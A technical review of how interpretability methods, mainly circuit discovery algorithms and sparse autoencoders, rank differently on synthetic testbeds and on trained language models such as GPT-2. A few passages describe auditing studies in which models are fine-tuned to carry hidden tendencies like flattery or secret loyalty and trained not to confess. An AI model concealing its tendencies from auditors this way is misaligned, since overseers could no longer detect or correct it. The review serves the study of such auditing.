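# Interpretability method rankings that reverse between synthetic testbeds and trained language models

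## How interpretability methods are tested and what a ranking reversal is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which predict the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Both read from and add to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a given input. They depend on the network's weights, which are the same for every input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using gradient descent, to improve the model's predictions. No engineer chooses the algorithm that training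 produces, and nobody has a description of it.

Interpretability methods are hard to check. Researchers can compare an image classifier's answers with labels, but they have no label for an output such as "these twelve attention heads do the task." *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that protocols for judging explanations are hard to check for the same reason. Before trusting a protocol, researchers would need to see it separate true explanations from false ones, and they don't have the true explanations for the models they care about. They have instead developed many substitute measures. A review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) counted more than 400 metrics for explanation quality.

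Researchers can test an interpretability method in two ways. They can build a model or dataset whose inner workings they know in advance (a testbed) and compare the method's output with that known answer (the ground truth). Or they can use ordinary trained models, where the correct answer is unknown, and rely on indirect evidence. The method that performs best in one kind of test does not always perform best in the other.

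### Three families of methods

Circuit discovery tries to find a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit discovery method scores each connection, or edge, for its importance on such prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The direct way to score an edge is to ablate it, which means replacing the signal it carries, and measure how much the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the signal's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on a different prompt (resampling). Ablating every edge separately is slow, so some methods estimate the effects from gradients, and others learn a mask over all edges at once.

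Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. Models seem to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions by letting the directions for different concepts overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and because of it, single dimensions rarely have a clean meaning. An SAE is a small network trained to approximate an activation vector a as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, plus an offset. It computes f = σ(E(a − b) + c), where the matrix E and the vectors b and c are learned and σ sets most entries to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as â = Df + b. Each entry of f is a latent, meant to stand for one concept or feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training minimises the squared error between a and â, usually with a penalty for using many latents. L0 is the average number of latents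 active on one input. SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity and in the other constraints they place on the latents.

Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, using little or no information from inside the network. A common approach, in the notation of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, is to alter a group of input features S and record the change, f(x) − f(x \ S), where f is now the model's output. S might be a patch of pixels in an image or a word in a text. Methods differ in what they replace S with and how they combine the results, and they often give high scores to different parts of the input for the same prediction.

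### Four kinds of testbed

The most transparent testbed is a compiled transformer, whose weights come from a program rather than from training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The paper's running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns each operation into an MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weight matrices. In the finished model, one MLP marks the tokens that are x, a head in the next attention layer averages those marks, and the remaining two blocks do nothing. A circuit discovery method should return that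 MLP and that attention head. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights, so that methods can be tested on more than a handful of cases.

Such models are unusual, though, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta and colleagues tried to keep the known circuit while recovering some realism. They trained semi-synthetic transformers by gradient descent, with constraints that make them implement a chosen circuit. Each variable in the circuit is first assigned to a component of the network. During training, they run the circuit and the network on one input, replace the variable's value in both with its value on another input, and penalise the network if its output then differs from the circuit's. An earlier version of the procedure did only this, so components with no assigned role could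 do part of the computation undetected. The strict version also swaps signals in the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

InterpBench, the resulting collection, contains 86 models. Their weights look much more like those of an ordinary network, but each model is tiny and runs a single algorithm. The ground truth also depends somewhat on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation instead of swapping values, components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

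An SAE needs only activations, so its testbed doesn't need a transformer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from predefined features. It fixes a set of directions d₁ to d_N, randomly chooses which features fire and how strongly, and adds up the result: a = c₁d₁ + … + c_N d_N + b. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to fire together, and 10,880 of them are arranged in trees where a specific feature ("golden retriever", say) can fire only if its parent ("dog") does. Because the directions and firings are known, it is possible to measure how many features an SAE has found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. The data are built to satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, that concepts are directions, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model,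 but success here doesn't show that it will.

Data of this kind contain no language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) offers a middle case between such data and ordinary language models. It trains a five-layer model on children's stories and lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire at once. The units that make up each MLP's output are therefore known exactly, although nobody designed what they mean.

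The last kind of testbed is a full-sized language model with a planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each tendency with either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. This produced 56 target models. An investigator agent (another language model) questions a target using a given tool and submits ten guesses about its tendency, and a classifier checks whether any guess matches. The ground truth is the planted behaviour and does not include which components produce it.

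Planting a behaviour in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports screening 13 AuditBench models against a standard fixed in advance, which required the behaviour to appear in more than half the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in the unmodified model. Seven passed. The failures may partly reflect a stricter test, since Sheshadri and colleagues had found all of their 70B targets more prone to their planted behaviours than the original model. Even so, an auditing tool that finds nothing in a weakly planted model has not necessarily failed.

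For input attribution, the planted answer is usually in the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth" in this setting. It can mean the features that determined the label when the data was generated, or the features the trained model uses. For example, a bird classifier may have learned to use the background even though the beak determines the species label. An attribution method that highlights the background is then wrong in the first sense and right in the second.

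### Evidence on ordinary trained models

Researchers have worked out circuits by hand for a few tasks in small pretrained models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four of these: IOI (963 edges), Greater-Than, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year (235 edges), completing Python docstrings (24 edges) and predicting acronym letters (8 attention heads). Each can serve as a reference circuit, the standard against which researchers compare a discovered circuit. A testbed also supplies a reference circuit, which is more reliable. Hand-found circuits do not fully reproduce the model's behaviour, as Gupta and colleagues note, and they may not be the real mechanism, so a discovered circuit that differs from the hand-found one may be more accurate.

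Faithfulness does without a reference. It measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, define it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the margin by which the model favours one answer over another, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the margin is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4. The weakness of this measure is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so they compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and it means a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacement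 signals.

Downstream tasks test whether a method is useful more than whether its findings are true. Researchers apply the method to a practical task, such as classifying text, steering a model's behaviour or auditing it, and judge the method by the results. Many SAE scores are proxy metrics, which stand in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits several of them, including one that tests whether a classifier restricted to a few latents can recognise a text's language or a person's profession. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool helps an agent predict how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Researchers can check the prediction by running the edited prompt, even though the behaviour's full cause remains unknown.

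Controlled tests are hard to weigh against evidence from use. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, put tests with known ground truth in the fourth of five tiers of evidence, below predictions that later experiments confirm. They also complain that researchers often validate a method on only a handful of examples.

### When a swap is a reversal

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) already raised the possibility that findings from Tracr, a synthetic testbed, may not transfer to trained language models. A ranking reversal is a form of non-transfer in which method A beats method B in one setting and loses to it in another, both times by more than measurement noise. The scores below are invented and shown with 95% intervals.

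| Case | A on testbed | B on testbed | A on trained model | B on trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| Swap within noise | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |
| Lost lead | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |

The gap between A and B should be compared with the uncertainty of their difference. If the errors are independent, that uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, or about 0.03 for two scores with ± 0.02 and about 0.04 for two with ± 0.03. In the top row, both gaps are 0.10, well above the uncertainty in both settings. In the middle row, the order also flips, but gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 are too small to establish any order. The bottom row is easy to misreport because it shows that A has lost its lead, but not that B is better.

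Real tables contain swaps of the middle kind. *Pando* (2026) compares agents that use different interpretability tools to predict a model's decisions in three scenarios. In the car scenario, a tool labelled res_token scores 75.1% and the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were final predictions, scores 74.2%. In the policy scenario, the logit lens leads 76.4% to 74.8%. Each score has a 90% interval of about ±4 points, so neither lead shows that one tool is better.

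Error bars also differ in which sources of variation they cover. An interval computed over prompts leaves out the randomness of the scoring procedure, and neither that interval nor one computed over scoring reruns covers the variation between training runs of the same SAE design. Chanin measured the scoring randomness by evaluating one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. Two scores from single runs must differ by at least about 3.93 times the standard deviation across reruns for the difference to be trusted at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.008 on one probing metric and 0.083 on another metric, at a setting where the average score was 0.094.

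With more than two methods, researchers often summarise agreement between the two rankings by a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The correlation can be high even when the best method differs between the rankings. If four methods keep their order except that the top two swap places, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8, but anyone who picks the method with the best testbed score gets the second-best method for the trained model.

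### Model, score and task

Moving from a testbed to a trained model usually changes the model and the score, and often the task. A network that learned from ordinary text replaces a small or artificial one. The score can no longer measure recovery of a known answer, because none is available. The task often changes from naming the right edges or features to doing something useful with them. Any of these changes can reorder the methods. They are easy to miss when the task keeps the same name, as IOI does in MIB. On a semi-synthetic model, MIB scores methods by how well they rank true circuit edges above the rest. On four pretrained models, it scores them by how far faithfulness is from its ideal value across circuits of different sizes.

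Some experiments vary only one factor. Geng and colleagues varied how faithfulness was scored while keeping the model and circuits fixed. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also better matched the model's answers on fresh prompts. For Greater-Than, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. They also used resampling to judge which circuit was worse, which gives that ablation an advantage, but the ranking still clearly depends on which ablation the score uses.

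*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to plant the same quirks in models, matched how often the quirks appeared, and applied the same tools to each model. Scores differed widely between models. The training methods that hid a quirk best from one tool were not consistently those that hid it best from another. Such uneven effects can reverse the tools' ranking, whereas a training method that made quirks equally harder for every tool to find would leave the ranking unchanged.

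AuditBench compares tools on the task only in models with planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave accurate clues when their output was examined by itself but did not help the investigator agent. The agent used the tools too little, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a hypothesis.

Most comparisons change more than one thing at once. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, and found that none helped an agent predict the naturally occurring behaviours of unmodified models. They suspect that the difference comes from the planting, because a planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as content foreign to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation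 Differences* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves artificially strong signals. But the agent's question also changed, from "what is this model hiding?" to "would this edit matter?", and so did the scoring. The remedy depends on which change was responsible. More realistic planting would help if the problem is in the test models, but not if the tools fail because their output doesn't identify what caused what.

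## Circuit discovery algorithms on constructed transformers and on GPT-2

Researchers have tested circuit discovery algorithms mostly on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and on small transformers with a built-in circuit. The results differ between the two. Edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, beat the slower ACDC algorithm in an early comparison on human-found circuits, but it came last of five methods on the built-in circuits of InterpBench. Part of the difference may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models, and part from errors in the human-found circuits.

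### How the algorithms choose edges

These algorithms all start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is an ordinary example of the task, and the corrupted prompt has the same form but a different answer, or no clear one. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The corrupted prompt supplies the replacement signals for resampling.

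ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests edges one at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to imitate what human analysts do. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output towards the input. At each component it ablates one incoming edge and measures how far the predictions move from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It removes edge e for good if

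D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, G is the full model, H is what remains of the network so far, and τ is a threshold that the user sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On Greater-Than, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the human-found circuit. But ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, so some of the larger searches took hours. Its result can also depend on the order in which it visits the edges, as Conmy and colleagues saw on one task.

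Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component u to component v as

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a measure of the model's performance, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by this gradient. Computing the scores takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. EAP then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

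The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the curve. Suppose v applies tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, and the model's margin in favour of the right answer is tanh(z). The edge carries z = 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating it changes the margin by tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995, which reduces the margin to zero. But the slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, so EAP estimates a change of (0 − 3) × 0.0099 = −0.03. Suppose a second edge contributes 0.05w to the margin, where w falls from 2 to 0. EAP's estimate for this edge, −0.1, is exact. EAP therefore ranks the second edge above the first, although ablating the first changes the margin about ten times as much.

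EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, replaces the single slope with an average over n points between the corrupted input s′ and the clean input s:

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/n) Σ ∇L(s′ + (k/n)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to n

They use n = 5. If z rises evenly along this path in the example, the five slopes are taken at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Their average is 0.232, so the estimate becomes −0.70. More points bring it closer to −0.995. The formula blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input). A related version by Samuel Marks and colleagues blends component outputs instead. Hanna and colleagues found it slower but about equally good, and Gupta and colleagues ran this version on InterpBench.

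Averaging also allows more choices for the measure L. On the clean prompt, the KL divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use a measure specific to each task, such as the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers before it converts them to probabilities. EAP-IG can use the KL divergence because the gradient is not zero on blended inputs.

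EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with measured effects in a small model that completes Python docstrings and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). EAP greatly overestimated the effects of several edges from the embeddings, because the curve was steep at the clean prompt and flattened later. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes.

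Subnetwork probing learns which parts of a model to keep. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush developed it in 2021 to locate linguistic information in models, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted outputs. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty with weight λ pushes them towards 0. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. This version masks components, so it counts an edge as part of the circuit whenever it keeps both components the edge connects. An edgewise version gives every edge its own mask.

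### Early comparisons on human-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues scored the algorithms by how well they separated edges in the human-found circuit from all other edges. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included as the threshold varies. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Conmy and colleagues also tested HISP, a pruning method that scores components by their gradients. Their version amounts to attribution patching on components instead of edges. The docstring task uses a four-layer model, and the other two tasks use GPT-2 small.

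| Task | Measure optimised | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task-specific | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task-specific | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

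With the KL divergence, ACDC leads subnetwork probing by about 0.05 on every task. With task-specific measures, it falls well behind on two of the three. One likely reason is that some attention heads in the IOI circuit lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, so ACDC discards them when it optimises that measure. Conmy and colleagues called the results mixed, and Gupta and colleagues later read them as showing that the two methods were about equally good. ACDC's results on two compiled Tracr models also varied with the type of ablation. It recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with resampling.

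Syed and colleagues then compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of them, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. They found this surprising because EAP only approximates the effects that ACDC measures directly. They also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP kept for the docstring task, and the combination did better than EAP alone.

An approximation can score higher than the measurement it approximates if the reference circuit is wrong, and there is good reason to doubt these reference circuits. Conmy and colleagues ran each human-found circuit with everything else ablated. The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model. The docstring circuit, as they reconstructed it, had a logit difference of −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong answer. An ACDC circuit with 98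 edges reached 0.32, but at least 61 of its edges are missing from the 37-edge reference and therefore count as false positives when computing AUROC.

Gupta and colleagues found similar problems in the human-found IOI circuit when they ablated each component of GPT-2 small separately. Ablating a component inside the circuit changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. These averages exclude the first-layer MLP, which the original analysts did not study. Ablating it changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

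Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, judging circuits by faithfulness rather than by agreement with known circuits. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task and more faithful on many. Yet both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits found by direct ablation, so a ranking based on overlap could easily have missed the difference. Circuits found by directly ablating each edge were sometimes more faithful than those from either method.

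### The ranking on InterpBench

InterpBench provides ground-truth circuits that do not depend on human analysts. Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on its 16 main models, which implement small algorithms such as removing repeated tokens or classifying words by their emojis. They computed each method's AUROC over edges for each model and compared the methods in pairs. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method exceeds a randomly chosen score from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

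| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| ACDC over subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC over edgewise probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| Edgewise probing over EAP | 0.887 | 0.00003 |
| Subnetwork probing over EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and edgewise probing performed best, followed by ordinary subnetwork probing and then EAP. The order varied between models. On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

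Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That is slightly too strong, because a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models means only that the test could not separate them. They report using the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but the published p-values look like those of a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. The smallest, 0.000031, equals 2/2¹⁶, the lowest value a paired Wilcoxon test can give for 16 models, whereas an unpaired test with an effect size of 0.541 would give about 0.7. A paired test is the better choice here because every method ran on the same models. If the p-values do come from a paired test, ACDC's lead over edgewise probing is consistent but very small.

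ACDC's advantage over ordinary subnetwork probing is therefore clearer on InterpBench than on human-found circuits, but the order did not reverse. The order of ACDC and EAP did change, though it is uncertain whether this counts as a ranking reversal, because the evidence for EAP's earlier lead comes from three tasks with unreliable answer keys and no estimate of noise.

### Whether small gradients explain EAP's poor result

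Gupta and colleagues noticed that the InterpBench models had very small gradients. They suggest that this may come from training the models until they matched the chosen circuit on 100% of validation tests, and that the small gradients could explain the weak results of EAP and subnetwork probing. ACDC would not be affected because it measures effects directly. If they are right, EAP's low rank results partly from the training procedure and is weaker evidence of how it performs on ordinary models.

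Small gradients hurt EAP's ranking of edges only when they are small unevenly. If every gradient in a model were a hundred times smaller, every EAP score would shrink by the same factor, and AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the edges. In the tanh example, the order can change because the slope is nearly zero for the important edge and normal for the unimportant one.

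EAP-IG's good result fits this narrower version of the explanation. EAP-IG also relies on gradients, but it takes them at points between the two prompts, which suggests that the gradients are uninformative mainly at the clean prompt. The explanation works less well for subnetwork probing, because the edgewise version also learns by gradient descent and nearly matched ACDC. The ordinary version may do worse because it keeps every edge between two surviving components. This would have hurt its results less on the human-found IOI circuit, where Conmy and colleagues drew edges between all the heads in connected groups.

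The choice of loss function could instead explain EAP's results. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures such as the logit difference, while Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy, the standard training loss, on the 14 classification tasks. When there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by −(1 − p), which makes it a thousand times smaller at p = 0.999. Within one prompt, this doesn't change the order of the edges. But EAP averages its scores over many prompts, so the few on which the model is least certain of the right answer dominate the average. Any model that has nearly mastered its task would have this problem, however it was trained.

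A model is less certain on blended inputs, so both explanations predict that EAP-IG will do well. The InterpBench results therefore do not distinguish between them, but running EAP with the logit difference on the same models would help. EAP's weakness relative to EAP-IG is not just a product of InterpBench, because Hanna and colleagues found the same order on GPT-2 small. EAP's position relative to ACDC is more doubtful.

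### How far the InterpBench models resemble ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues checked the realism of their semi-synthetic models by running ACDC on three models of the same task: the compiled Tracr model, the semi-synthetic model, and a "natural" transformer trained in the ordinary way. At each threshold they mean-ablated everything ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. If ACDC behaves similarly on two models, their accuracy should rise and fall together as the threshold changes. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural model was 0.80 for the semi-synthetic models and 0.57 for the Tracr models. Semi-synthetic models trained with the earlier, less strict procedure reached 0.86, so the extra constraints may reduce realism slightly, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim.

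The semi-synthetic models are also a harder test. ACDC's AUROC over edges was higher on the semi-synthetic version than on the Tracr version for only five tasks.

This check has two gaps. First, it used only ACDC, which takes no gradients, so it cannot show whether gradients behave the same way in the semi-synthetic models as in natural ones. A difference in gradients might be distorting EAP's rank. Second, the natural models were trained in the ordinary way, but they were as small as the semi-synthetic ones and learned the same single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks.

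Gupta and colleagues warn that results on such small models may not carry over to larger ones. They still regard InterpBench as a minimum standard because they think a method that cannot find the right circuit there will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This inference is safe only if the failure is unrelated to how they built the testbed. If their explanation for EAP's results is correct, EAP could fail on InterpBench and do better on a language model.

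Model size may also matter for the leading methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on trained language models, using circuits of the same size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2–15%. The two methods had been nearly tied on InterpBench.

EAP-IG's collapse on larger models may come from how its scores are turned into a circuit rather than from the scores themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that choosing the top k edges independently can leave pieces that do not connect the input to the output. Such a circuit cannot work, but the missing connection barely affects AUROC, which evaluates each edge separately. Hanna and colleagues had already found that a greedy search, which assembles the circuit step by step, produced more faithful circuits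 than taking the highest-scoring edges. Switching from AUROC to recovered accuracy could therefore produce much of the gap even if small and large models did not differ.

### Edge Pruning and CircuitLasso

Researchers have also run two newer methods on both constructed and trained models. One is Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). It is close to edgewise subnetwork probing. It learns a mask for every edge that mixes clean and corrupted signals, and minimises the KL divergence while pushing towards a target number of removed edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, so they added masks for whole components, which can remove many edges at once.

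Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, one that computes the running fraction of x's and one that reverses a list. Bhaskar and colleagues also compared it with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small, evaluating the circuits on fresh prompts. For IOI with a single sentence template and for choosing a gendered pronoun, its circuits were about as faithful as the others at larger sizes and more faithful at small ones. It was clearly ahead on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On the 30-template version of IOI, it needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for the same faithfulness.

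The Tracr result agrees with the GPT-2 result but adds little to it. ACDC had also recovered the two Tracr circuits perfectly using zero ablation, so the compiled models are too easy to separate the two methods, which differed only on the more varied language tasks. Edge Pruning has some advantage in the GPT-2 comparison because it directly optimises the KL divergence used as the faithfulness score, but it also produced better-performing circuits by logit difference and the other task-specific measure.

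CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, uses neither ablation nor gradients through the model. It records the activations X of all components over many prompts, then predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components with a sparse linear regression:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

A nonzero entry A[i, j] means that component i helps predict component j, and the method treats this as an edge. The penalty λ sets weak connections to zero. Because the method uses only observational data from the model, an edge shows that two components vary together, and Yin and colleagues caution against reading its weight as an exact causal effect.

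Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench's 16 main models and its IOI model, counting both missed and false edges in the final circuit as errors. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per model, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors, slightly fewer than EAP-IG, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version. Yin and colleagues describe the result as efficiency "at parity of accuracy".

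The detailed results for the 16 main models suggest that parity is too favorable a description. The circuits in these models have only 2 to 8 edges each, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.31 errors.

| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Total errors | Models with no true edge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 6 of 16 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 | 1 of 16 |
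| CircuitLasso (linear) | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 | 4 of 16 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 16 of 16 |

CircuitLasso ties with EAP-IG on 12 models and does worse on the other four. It avoids false edges slightly better but is more likely to miss the circuit entirely. EAP is barely better than returning nothing. The ranking seems to change on the IOI model, the only one whose circuit comes from a language task. Subtracting the 16 main models from the overall averages implies about 12 errors for EAP there and about 16 for each of the other two methods. This moves EAP from last place to first, though only on a single model.

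On trained language models, Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with SHIFT, which uses activation patching to find sparse autoencoder latents that influence a classifier. A person then removes the latents that reflect an irrelevant cue. The classifier had to predict people's professions from biographies, after training on data in which profession and gender were correlated. The models were Pythia-70M, which is small, and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When the classifier was retrained after the removal, CircuitLasso reached 94.2%, 95.1% and 96.9% accuracy on the three models respectively, against 93.1%, 94.2% and 96.0% for SHIFT. On the largest model, CircuitLasso took about 2 minutes and SHIFT took 18, not counting the time for human inspection.

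The speed advantage therefore held in both settings. Accuracy is harder to compare because Yin and colleagues did not run EAP or EAP-IG on the language models, so how those methods rank against CircuitLasso there is unknown. The profession task also did not require a circuit in the usual sense. CircuitLasso predicted the profession from a single layer's latents, which amounts to training a sparse linear classifier. Yin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness, not as a test of learning circuits across layers.

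## One set of circuit methods scored on both kinds of model

Most of the comparisons so far set results on constructed models beside other teams' results on GPT-2, often obtained with different methods. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gives a more direct comparison because it scores the same ten circuit discovery methods on both kinds of model. It uses the IOI task for both a semi-synthetic transformer with a known circuit and trained language models. The ranking on the known circuit is almost unrelated to the ranking on GPT-2 small. Much of the mismatch comes from one method, exact edge activation patching, which ranks last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. But that method also does badly on Qwen-2.5, another trained model, so the split is not simply between constructed and trained models.

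### The methods and the two scores

To have a model with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI transformer, closely following Gupta and colleagues' procedure. It has 6 layers of 4 attention heads each and implements a simplified version of the circuit that human analysts found in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The other trained models are Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Three of the ten methods were too slow or needed too much memory to run on the two largest models.

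Exact edge activation patching resamples each edge separately and measures the change in the logit difference, which EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three replacement signals: the value on the corrupted prompt ("counterfactual"), the mean, and an "optimal" constant vector, learned to harm the model's predictions as little as possible when inserted. They also ran both versions of EAP-IG, "inputs", which blends token embeddings, and "activations", which blends component outputs. Node attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, scores individual neurons instead of edges. Information flow routes counts an edge as important if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, and uses no ablation. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over all edges together.

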